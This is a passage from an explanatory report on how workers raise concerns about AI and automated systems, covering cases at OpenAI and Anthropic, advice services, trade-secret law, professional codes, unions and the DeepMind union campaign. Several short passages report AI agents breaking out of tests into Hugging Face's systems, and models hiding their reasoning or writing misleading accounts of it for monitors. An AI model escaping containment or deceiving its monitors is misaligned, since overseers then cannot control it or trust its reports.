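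Publicity affected the exit terms within weeks, and OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy. The request for an anonymous reporting route took longer. California's law requiring large frontier developers to provide one came into force 19 months after the letter, and the letter was at most one of the reasons for the law.

### Earlier warnings inside OpenAI

In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with a concern that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Months later, in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests and into Hugging Face's systems. The evidence for the exchange comes from The New York Times, which saw the messages. Marcus (2026), a severe critic of OpenAI,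 reproduces the opening of the newspaper's article in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

The two employees spoke to the newspaper anonymously, and there is no public information about how OpenAI treated them. Lawmakers later wrote in a letter that OpenAI did not mention the employees' warnings when it replied to a congressional inquiry on 31 August. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) is about that letter.

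Since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, other staff had complained about how OpenAI protected its own secrets. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many of its projects. The staff who complained told senior leaders and the board, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. In August 2026, more than three and a half years after the launch, the executive in charge of security reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. OpenAI says that it has invested heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

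### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned on 8 September 2026. He was concerned that AI systems were improving very quickly and that nobody yet knew how to control them safely, but he had no single fault to report. In a series of posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026).

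One of Coxon's colleagues wrote in a staff group chat that he had only said publicly what they had all been saying, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. The same article quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon's warning was a forecast, so it is much harder to check than a claims file. Other researchers disagree with him, according to NPR.

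Executives responded within days. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Altman and others quickly agreed. Altman also promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations or regulation.

Coxon probably sped up a change that had already begun. The Hugging Face break-in had alarmed many researchers, and in July more than a thousand staff at top AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown. But the companies had reasons to hesitate, including planned share sales, competition from China, and the fear that an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law. Coxon's resignation did not lead directly to the shutdown of any model, and it ended the inside access that had informed his warning.

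### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. One of their concerns was chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer or act. Overseers can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that argued for preserving this record, and Wang was a co-author.

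In the summer of 2026, Balesni, Korbak and Wang raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control. Balesni sent colleagues, including the chief scientist, a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research, that companies avoid such designs. When Redwood and METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, Korbak was their technical contact. Wang publicly supported a slower pace of development.

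On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

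Both sides agree on the outline of those events and that Wang opened an email in an executive's inbox. Both also say they support outside safety assessment. They disagree about whether the researchers had mishandled confidential information and why OpenAI dismissed them.

The researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders. Balesni says the company had authorised him to discuss his own proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed OpenAI's secrets from it first. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Korbak says he was told he had used unsanctioned channels, but not what he had said or when, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. Wang says she had access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, opened the email by mistake and reported this at once. Balesni called the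 stated grounds a pretext. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They added that OpenAI encourages critical debate about safety and generally keeps employment matters private. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once. It also said that the use of Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not in itself the problem.

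Some of the surrounding evidence favours OpenAI. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, records that all three had expressed alarm in public before their dismissal. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. The company had tolerated this criticism, at least for a time. It also had good reason to guard its designs. Even Anthropic, which agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's, excludes model architectures from what its own staff should share with them.

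On the other hand, OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether the breaches were serious or whether the company would have dismissed someone who did the same things for a reason unrelated to safety. Both accounts may be partly true, because talking to an outside investigator can be safety work and also break a company's communication rules, particularly if those rules are unclear. The researchers' letter describes policies that OpenAI was developing during the investigation.

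California's SB 53 does not protect workers' reports to outside research groups such as METR or Redwood.

The researchers warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. In an open letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with outside auditors. OpenAI has since said that it ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood inside the company, so this work did not stop, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The effect on staff is harder to measure, because the evidence that they are afraid comes mainly from the three researchers, and anyone who was afraid would have little reason to say so publicly.

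On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November, but as members of the House minority they cannot compel the company to answer. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which is not a legal finding. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the dismissals.

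### Staff fears about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. These sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

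Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company attributed these steps to the staff who spoke to Axios, so the effect of the staff's warnings is unknown.

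Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they can't show what share of several thousand employees agrees. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders also can't check what each person saw. Still, their inside access matters more if companies keep their strongest models in-house. Outside users and researchers would then have fewer chances to find faults, and employees would be among the few people who could.

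### Why warnings failed

Disbelief explains only part of this history. Taylor had evidence in individual files, and Campbell, according to the Royal Commission, already knew that the original proposal was misleading. OpenAI's executives reportedly answered a warning about poor monitoring by pointing to the release schedule. The recipients wanted budget savings in the first case and to meet a launch date in the second, so more proof might not have changed their decisions. Disbelief is a better explanation when the warning is a forecast, such as Coxon's, because informed people can look at the same models and reasonably disagree.

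Other warnings did not reach anyone able and willing to act. Taylor's first messages went to a supervisor and a help desk, neither of which could change government policy. The managers who read Palmen's memo could have taken her advice further but did not. Transformer reported that an early 2024 investigation into Altman's conduct at OpenAI gave employees no confidential way to share information with the investigators. A direct route to the top would help in cases like these, but it was not enough for Taylor, whose second warning went straight to the head of the department.

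Even before any retaliation happens, fear of it keeps some workers silent and leads others to report anonymously. Anonymous warnings are easier to ignore and harder to follow up, because nobody can ask the worker questions. Workers may also fear penalties other than dismissal. OpenAI's exit terms put departing employees' savings at risk, and Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI regulation, told The New York Times that many researchers had kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. The clearest case of alleged retaliation among these cases is that of the three OpenAI researchers, and OpenAI denies retaliating.

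These cases therefore need different remedies. Protection from retaliation might have led more OpenAI staff to sign the 2024 letter by name, but it would have done little to shorten Robodebt, because Taylor had already sent a warning under her own name to the person in charge.

### What going public achieved

Organisations often responded faster to publicity than to internal reports. OpenAI promised to change its exit terms soon after they became public, and Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned. Managers had set Palmen's advice aside for years before the disclosure of her memo led to an independent investigation and a parliamentary debate.

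The results were mostly changes to contracts, promises about future conduct and inquiries into past events. The Australian government set up the Robodebt Royal Commission in August 2022, 33 months after the scheme had ended. Its findings helped establish who was responsible but came too late to prevent any debt notices.

Public attention is also unreliable. Juliette Powell, a New York University researcher who has studied employee protests, told TechRepublic that open letters from staff achieve little without wider public support. Coxon spoke after the Hugging Face break-in had made AI safety a major news story. A compliance officer who finds a mistake in how software averages income may have better evidence but get no public attention.

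## Legal, technical and professional advice for workers with a concern

Workers who are unsure about a fault can ask for advice before they report it. They usually need to know whether the problem is dangerous or unlawful, and what they may safely say about it.

A technical expert can tell a worker whether a practice is dangerous, and a lawyer can say whether it is illegal and whether the worker may collect evidence of it. Suppose a claims examiner notices that the software refuses nearly every claim that comes with a handwritten medical letter. A software specialist could explain that the system probably can't read handwriting. The examiner would need a lawyer to find out whether the refusals break insurance rules, and whether copying a few files as evidence would breach the claimants' privacy. Workers may need both kinds of advice, because whether a practice is legal doesn't determine how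 much harm it does.

Professional bodies publish codes on what their members should do when they see danger. In some countries, a works council can also call in its own expert.

### Third Opinion

Third Opinion is a free service for people who work on frontier AI and want an expert's view of a concern without revealing confidential information. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), formerly OAISIS, launched and runs the service. According to OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*, a year of research found that the lack of a trusted, neutral adviser was a major obstacle to dealing with problems in AI.

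AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains the process through an invented employee called Tom. His lab tests its models but doesn't publish the results, and he can't tell whether he is overreacting.

1. Tom writes a question with no confidential details: "Should my lab publish their model evals?" (Evals are tests of a model's abilities or safety.) AIWI's rule of thumb is that a knowledgeable colleague who saw the question should not be able to work out where it came from.
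2. He submits it from his own computer through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and receives login details. AIWI keeps no email address for him, so he has to log in every day or two to look for a reply.
3. On an anonymous call, Tom and the AIWI team refine the question. It becomes a request for the considerations that should decide whether a lab publishes its tests, and for examples from leading labs.
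4. Tom suggests two researchers and AIWI adds a third. Experts must be independent of his employer and accept confidentiality terms before they see the question.
5. The experts answer over about three weeks, and AIWI passes on any follow-up questions.
6. Tom can stop there, or AIWI can refer him to an organisation with lawyers, to whom he can reveal confidential facts. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

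AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* adds that, where the law allows, AIWI can introduce the same experts to the worker's lawyers, who may know whistleblowing law well but know less about AI.

In the example, Tom uses the answers to argue for a better policy at his lab. Real users may do worse, since AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. There is no known public count of how many people have used Third Opinion or how many concerns were justified.

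### Legal support

Legal privilege generally keeps conversations between a client and a lawyer confidential, even in court. A worker can therefore tell a lawyer facts that they have to leave out of a question to Third Opinion. AIWI's conversations with workers lack this protection, and a court could order AIWI to hand over any it hasn't yet deleted.

In the UK, the charity Protect gives workers free, privileged advice on how to raise a concern and how the law protects them. Protect's *Free, confidential whistleblowing advice* states that the charity does not represent workers at employment tribunals and has no power to investigate their concerns.

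Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) reports 3,589 new cases in 2025, 8% more than the year before. Of the people who gave feedback, 89% said they understood their rights and options better after talking to an adviser. But few callers gave feedback, and those who found the advice useful may have been more willing to reply.

Psst, a non-profit for technology workers, takes on workers at an earlier stage. Its notice *Psst… do you work at a tech or AI company?* invites messages from those who have seen something worrying but are not sure it matters. They write to Psst through an encrypted online "Safe", which only its legal team can read. The first consultation is privileged and can be anonymous, according to AIWI's *Psst.org*.

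The Safe can also hold a worker's report until enough colleagues have reported the same company for the reports to be released together, according to *Identity verification and collective safety with Psst*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab. No worker has to go first, but the wait has no fixed end. Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, its co-founder Jennifer Gibson told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. At the time, it had five employees and a network of outside lawyers, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*.

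The Signals Network offers whistleblowers legal help, secure communications, psychological support and some money for living costs. Its *2025 in focus* reports that it received 556 requests in 2025 and directly supported 79 whistleblowers, or about one in seven. Technology and AI made up 11% of the supported cases, or about nine people. Some of the requests it did not take on may have been outside its remit, so these figures do not show how many people needed help and went without. Demand has since risen further, and its *This is a wake up call* reports 220 requests in the first three months of 2026.

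The Signals Network's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) describes the organisation's clients as a selected group who have contributed to published reports of significant wrongdoing. An engineer with only a suspicion might not qualify, although The Signals Network also advises people before they disclose anything, according to AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees*.

Another organisation, LASST, runs a legal defence fund for AI safety whistleblowers who face legal problems in the US. AIWI estimates that legal fees in a retaliation case usually range from $20,000 to $200,000, so some workers may get legal advice only if it is free.

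### The US trade-secret immunity

Workers may be afraid to show a lawyer internal documents that contain trade secrets. In the US, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) removes part of that risk. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (GovInfo, *Title 18*). According to the law firm Troutman, Congress wanted to stop employers from bullying whistleblowers with the threat of a trade-secret lawsuit.

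A worker who sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation may also give the trade secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as they file any document containing it under seal, so the public can't see it. Employers must include notice of this immunity in contracts that cover confidential information, so workers can check their own contracts for it.

The immunity has gaps that matter for AI. It does not clearly cover an engineer who thinks an agent is dangerous but suspects no illegality. Its wording also does not cover sending the same file to an outside researcher or a journalist. Because the section deals with trade-secret law, an employer might still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, a risk to discuss with the lawyer before handing over any documents.

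### Professional codes and licences

The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for people who work in computing, obliges members to report signs of system risks that might result in harm. Under the code, whistleblowing may be necessary if managers do nothing, but members should first assess the situation carefully because misguided reports can do harm. The US National Society of Professional Engineers is stricter, requiring engineers to notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority if somebody overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property.

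In the UK, the Nursing and Midwifery Council's code requires nurses to act without delay if they believe patients are at risk, and to escalate the concern if necessary. The Council also decides who may practise, so a nurse who ignores a dangerous alarm setting could lose the right to practise, and a hospital manager who tells the nurse to ignore it knows this.

A nurse's objection carries weight because the hospital can't replace the nurse with somebody who isn't registered. The nurse can also point to a duty that the hospital did not create and can't waive. Some places add legal protection. Texas, for instance, forbids employers to punish a nurse for refusing to do something that would break the state's nursing rules, provided the nurse gives that reason when refusing.

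Most software workers have nothing similar. They don't need a licence to write or supervise software, and they don't have to join the ACM, which can at most expel members who break its code of ethics. An engineer who cites the code may persuade a manager, but the company can immediately give the task to someone else.

A licensed nurse can say with authority that a patient is deteriorating and that no alarm sounded, but may need a software specialist to find out why the alarm did not sound.

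### An AI agent at 14:00

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer sees an AI agent making 20 changes an hour to a live system, day and night, and finds no sign that anyone has reviewed them.

| Adviser | What the engineer can reveal | What the adviser could say | By when | Changes by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code | Nothing | Members should report signs of risk | At once | 0 |
| Protect, by phone (UK) | All the relevant facts | How to raise the concern and whether the law protects the engineer | Perhaps within an hour | 20 |
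| Protect, by web form (UK) | The main facts | The same | Its target is three working days | 1,440 |
| Lawyers at Psst, LASST or The Signals Network | An outline first, then the full facts | Whether the changes may be unlawful, and whom the engineer may tell | No published time | Unknown |
| Third Opinion | A general question without identifying details | When a company should let an agent change a live system without human review | About three weeks, as in Tom's case | About 10,000 |

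Protect's phone line is open at that time on a Tuesday, but it cuts off waiting calls after five minutes, so the engineer may have to redial. On a Wednesday afternoon the line would be closed until the next morning. For urgent cases, workers can reach Psst through the messaging app Signal, and AIWI's *LASST* describes the fund as moving quickly, but neither Psst nor the fund promises an answer by a particular time.

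A chatbot answers within seconds and can help a worker find an adviser. Rastello reports in *Why requests from would-be whistleblowers are surging* that several people have come to The Signals Network because ChatGPT recommended it. Describing the case to the chatbot is riskier. In The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI* (2026), the employment lawyer Dave Jochnowitz warns that putting sensitive details into an AI system could have legal repercussions for the worker.

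For a worker worried about changes an agent is making to a live system, the best technical adviser is probably a colleague who runs that system. Unlike an outside adviser, that colleague can read the logs and find out in minutes whether an automated check approved the changes, whether the team can undo them, and who can stop the agent.

AIWI recommends contacting a lawyer before acting, because even an internal report can lead to retaliation. This makes sense for an accusation against a senior manager, but it seems too cautious for a live fault, where the agent makes another change every three minutes and asking a colleague an ordinary question carries little risk. The engineer can ask the colleague now and call a lawyer later if the answer is evasive or someone tells them to drop the matter.

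### Missing facts and late calls

Third Opinion protects the engineer by leaving out details that the expert may need. Whether unreviewed changes are dangerous depends on what the system does, what the agent has permission to change, and how easily the team can reverse a mistake. A precise description of these might identify the company, so the expert can give only a conditional answer, such as that automatic changes are acceptable on a test server but not on one that handles payments. That answer is still useful to an engineer who knows which kind of server it is, but much less so to one who can't tell how serious the facts are or which of them matter.

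A lawyer can avoid the problem by bringing in a technical expert under privilege, and LASST's fund can pay for one where appropriate. The expert then sees more of the facts, but the worker must first find a lawyer, who must then find an expert, which adds to the delay.

Many workers also seek advice late. AIWI believes that most insiders seek support "(far) too late", but publishes no figures to support this. Protect's data also suggest that workers ask late. In 2025, 71% of its callers reported being victimised, bullied or pushed towards resignation after raising concerns, so most had already spoken up. Workers whose managers fix the problem have little reason to ring a charity, so callers are not typical of all workers who report a fault.

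Protect gives the example of Georgia, a shop worker who reported her manager for overcharging a customer and asked her employer to keep her name confidential. The company questioned her in front of the manager and dismissed her the next day. She called Protect only when the deadline for a tribunal claim was close. Its advisers told her she could also bring claims against the individuals responsible, and she later won a five-figure settlement. Earlier advice could have helped her plan the report, but might not have stopped the company from revealing her name.

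Good advice also can't make an employer listen. In 2025, 38% of whistleblowers told Protect that their concerns had been ignored.

### Mistaken concerns and careless disclosures

Advice can settle a mistaken concern before it becomes an accusation. An engineer, for example, may learn that an approved automated check reviews every change, and that companies commonly use such checks for changes that are easy to reverse. Nobody then has to investigate a false alarm, and the engineer doesn't spend weeks worrying. AIWI hopes that expert answers will reassure many of the people who ask.

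Legal advice can also prevent a careless disclosure. An angry engineer might send screenshots of the company's code to a journalist, although SB 53 does not protect reports to the press. A lawyer could suggest a confidential report to the state Attorney General instead and explain which evidence the engineer may keep. In the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, much depends on what they shared and whether they had permission. A worker can settle those points more easily before sending a message than after an investigation begins.

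Some workers don't know where they can take a concern. One of Protect's callers took theirs to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, and said that before the call they had not thought this was an option.

Workers can get much of this advice before anything goes wrong. If an engineer has already read the company's reporting policy, asked a lawyer about the confidentiality agreement and found out who can stop the AI agent, they can make the right decision when a problem arises without waiting for an adviser.

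## Trade unions and works councils

A trade union or works council can negotiate for everyone who works with an automated system, sometimes before the employer starts using it, whereas a lawyer or technical expert usually advises one worker about one concern. Workers choose whether to join a union, which negotiates a binding agreement on working conditions with their employer through collective bargaining. A works council represents all employees at a workplace, including those who are not in a union.

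Their main tools come into play at different stages:

| Tool | Who starts it | How long it usually takes | What the system does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and consultation | The employer, before introducing the system | Weeks to months | Stays off if the law requires the works council's consent; otherwise the employer can start it after consulting |
| Bargained clause | The union or the employer, often when an agreement is due for renewal | Months, and often more than a year for a first agreement | Usually keeps running |
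| Grievance | A worker or the union, after the employer breaks the agreement | Weeks for a manager's answer, often a year or more for an arbitrator's | Keeps running |
| Strike | The union, usually after a vote | Days or weeks of notice, then days to months | Stops only if it cannot run without the strikers |

### Consultation before a system starts

In Germany, employees can elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent staff, though most small workplaces have none. Section 90 of the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to tell the council in good time about plans to use AI, and to discuss them while the council's suggestions can still affect the plans. The employer can then go ahead even if the council objects.

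Section 87(1) no. 6 is stronger because it requires the council's consent to the introduction and use of "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Germany's Federal Labour Court interprets this to include any device capable of monitoring staff, whatever the employer intends. Claims software that records which examiner overrode which refusal would therefore need the council's consent.

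The rule is meant to protect workers from surveillance, and it gives the council no direct say over the software's error rate. But most office software records what its users do, so the council has some influence over nearly every new system. The council could agree to the claims software on condition that managers never use the record of overrides in appraisals. An examiner would then have less reason to let a doubtful refusal stand.

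If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. It has an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair. If the sides can't agree on a chair, a labour court has four weeks to appoint one, although either side can appeal. The committee may need several meetings, and the law sets no deadline for its decision. Its ruling replaces an agreement, but only on matters that need the council's consent. For example, it could ban the use of override records in appraisals, but it couldn't order an insurer to hire more examiners.

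The employer may not use the system until there is an agreement or a ruling. If it does, the works council can ask a labour court to stop it, and in urgent cases the court can make an interim order. This makes the right of consent, which Germans call co-determination, much more useful than consultation alone.

If the council's work requires an outside expert to help it understand the software, Section 80(3) lets it bring one in at the employer's cost. Since a reform in 2021, the council no longer has to prove that it needs an expert when it has to assess the introduction or use of AI. It must still agree with the employer on the person and the fee, which can cause delay. The expert can examine the system itself, unlike the experts at Third Opinion, who see only an anonymous question.

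The Hamburg labour court set a limit on the right of consent in January 2024. A company had let its staff use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, through a web browser with private accounts they paid for themselves. It had also published rules for using the chatbot, such as a duty to label work done with AI. The works council asked the court to make the company block ChatGPT and withdraw the rules, but the court refused. OpenAI might record what people typed, but the company couldn't access those records, so it couldn't use them to monitor anyone. The browser kept records too, but an existing agreement with the council covered the browser. The court also held that the rules didn't need the council's consent because they were about how staff did their work.

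This was a first-instance decision in urgent proceedings. The result would probably be different for company accounts with logs that managers can read. The ruling did not depend on the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. It creates a problem for anyone who has to trace errors, because an employer can avoid needing the council's consent by leaving the records where neither the employer nor the council can see them.

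### Agreements on how a system may be used

American workers rarely have anything like a works council. Where they have a recognised union, the employer must bargain with it before changing working conditions, but many agreements leave the choice of technology to management. The union may then have to wait until the agreement expires, sometimes several years later, to bargain over technology. Kelley (2024) reports in *Belaboring the Algorithm* that once bargaining begins, some unions seek new protections against AI and others update clauses on older technology.

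The national agreement between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters union contains one of these older clauses, which bars UPS from dismissing a driver solely because of GPS data unless the driver was dishonest. For other offences that warrant dismissal, the company must have "direct observation or other corroborating evidence".

Under the UPS clause, the dismissal can't go ahead until a person has checked the facts against something other than the machine's own record. A rule that required only a manager's approval would be weaker, because the manager could look at the same GPS trace and agree with it. But the clause doesn't stop a lesser penalty, such as a written warning, and its exception for dishonesty gives the company a reason to describe an offence as dishonest. The clause also protects drivers from a system that judges them, which is different from helping overseers correct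 a system that judges other people.

Nurses have sought agreements closer to what workers need when they oversee automated systems. The California Nurses Association has negotiated clauses with hospital chains under which new technology must not limit nurses' clinical judgement. A nurse can rely on such a clause when a hospital treats a computer's recommendation as an order. But the clause is a general principle, so it doesn't settle whether a nurse can skip a test that the software recommends, whether a doctor must approve this first, or what happens to a nurse who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong.

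Workers who are allowed to override an automated system may still find it easier and safer to follow it. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal described a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California whose patient triggered a sepsis alert. She believed the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can also raise the white blood cell count. The hospital's rules required a blood test. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval but said she would face discipline if she was wrong, so she drew the blood.

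There is little evidence on whether clauses about human judgement change what staff do, and no known study has measured whether an override clause leads to more overrides or fewer errors. The evidence is better for limits on surveillance. In case studies of telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway, published in 2023, Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady found that workers' representatives had won restrictions on how managers could use monitoring data.

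### Grievances and assignment despite objection

If an employer ignores a clause of the agreement, a worker or the union can file a formal complaint, called a grievance. In a typical American procedure, the worker's manager answers first, followed by more senior managers. If they reject the complaint, the union can take it to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides.

The worker generally has to obey the disputed order while the grievance is pending. American arbitrators call this "work now, grieve later", with an exception for serious danger. An examiner whose manager orders her to stop overriding refusals can complain that the order breaks the agreement, but if she disobeys it, the company may dismiss her for insubordination. After a year the arbitrator might cancel a warning, award back pay and order the company to follow the clause. In that year the claims system in the earlier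 example, at 12 wrong refusals an hour, would have wrongly refused almost 25,000 claims.

American nurses have a quicker way to put an objection on record. It is a form that many unions call an "assignment despite objection", and it works like this:

1. The nurse tells a supervisor that an assignment is unsafe, explains why, and asks for a specific change, such as another nurse or a working monitor.
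2. If the supervisor doesn't solve the problem, the nurse accepts the assignment and fills in the form. It records the time, the number of patients and staff, what was missing, and whom the nurse told.
3. Copies go to the manager and the union.
4. In many hospitals, a committee of nurses and managers later reviews the forms and looks for patterns. Under some agreements, the union can take an unresolved staffing problem to arbitration.

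A nurse could use the form to record that an early-warning system was producing more alerts than one person could check. If a patient then came to harm, the hospital could not easily claim that nobody had warned it. The form also supports the nurse's account, though it doesn't remove the nurse's duty to care for the patient properly.

But the nurse keeps working while the alerts continue, and only the first step, talking to the supervisor, is quick enough to fix anything during that shift. The form makes this conversation a little harder to dismiss, since the supervisor knows that a written record will follow.

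Many forms from one ward can help a union prove that a hospital is persistently understaffed. New York nurses went on strike in January 2023 and won agreements that let arbitrators order payments for understaffing. That April, an arbitrator awarded about $127,000 to nurses in the neonatal intensive care unit at Mount Sinai Hospital. Payments of this size give a hospital some reason to fill future shifts, although they come only after nurses have worked understaffed ones.

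### Strikes

Strikes are too slow to address most faults in automated systems, because a union normally has to hold a vote first. In American hospitals it must also give ten days' notice, so that managers can arrange care for patients.

A strike stops an automated system only if the system needs the strikers' approval to act. If examiners only read a sample of refusals, the software keeps running during the strike, and nobody checks its work until they return. The same is true of an AI agent that can make changes without approval. As work becomes more automated, a strike interrupts it less and is more likely to remove only the human check.

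Unions can still use strikes to win rules that apply afterwards. Kelley mentions the 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors, in which AI was one of the main concerns. The writers struck for 148 days. Under the agreement that followed, studios can't require a writer to use generative AI, and must tell writers when material they are given was generated by it. A writer who distrusts the tool can therefore refuse to use it without asking a manager each time.

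### The Google DeepMind campaign

No frontier developer has yet signed an agreement like this with its researchers. London staff at Google DeepMind want it to be the first frontier AI laboratory with a union, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons development, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. Staff also object to Google's work for the Israeli and American militaries. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one employee said that hundreds of colleagues had signed petitions, but managers ignored these and gave "non-answers" at staff meetings.

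In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek Google's recognition of the union as their representative in bargaining. The result is weak evidence of support across the laboratory, because only union members could vote (Fortune, 2026) and no membership figures are public. The CWU and a second union, Unite, asked to represent about 1,000 staff.

Staff have four main demands, according to Computer Weekly. They want Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI, restore its commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse to work on a project on moral grounds. The last demand is the closest to an overseer's power to object, but it would let researchers only withdraw their own work, not halt a system already in use.

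Google rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Muvija M (2026) reports for Reuters that the offer opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend. Almost six months passed before the unions took the next step.

On 12 November they applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that decides disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result Google would have to respect. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith from the start and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff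 who opposed one.

The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that it would cover 1,200 staff. The organisers hoped that more than half would vote. Steinhorn's account of events inside the laboratory relies on two anonymous union supporters and a former employee who helped organise the campaign, so it is better evidence of their view of the dispute than of most employees' views.

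Similar cases suggest that the outcome of the DeepMind case is uncertain and could take a while. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at a single Apple shop in Cambridge. More than a year later, the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to recognition. At the same pace, the DeepMind case would last until late 2027. The Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier application by the CWU and Unite concerning Google UK, but Google still had no recognised union in the country in May 2026.

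Highly skilled staff may also vote against a union. At the British offices of Rockstar, which makes the Grand Theft Auto games, 75.3% voted against recognition in a ballot that opened on 12 November, the day of the DeepMind application. Pooran reports in *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal* that turnout was 93.2%, so low participation doesn't explain the result.

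Unions can now reach staff somewhat more easily. In November 2026 Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) links this to a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces.

#### What Google would have to discuss

Even if the unions win the ballot, Google may not have to negotiate about military contracts. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's managers argue that staff could bargain only over holiday pay and hours. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* also reports that business strategy and corporate governance fall outside collective bargaining, and that the unions' request covered pay, hours and holidays.

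Google's argument is broadly right about what the law requires. A British employer that has to recognise a union through this procedure only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, though it may agree to more. An ethics body or a right to refuse projects would therefore depend on how much pressure the staff could apply.

Google workers in Britain have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop work expected to improve products such as Gemini, the company's AI assistant. A research strike would delay the next version of Gemini but leave the current one running. British law protects strikes only when the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions or discipline, so a strike against a military contract might not be protected.

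### Letters and informal groups

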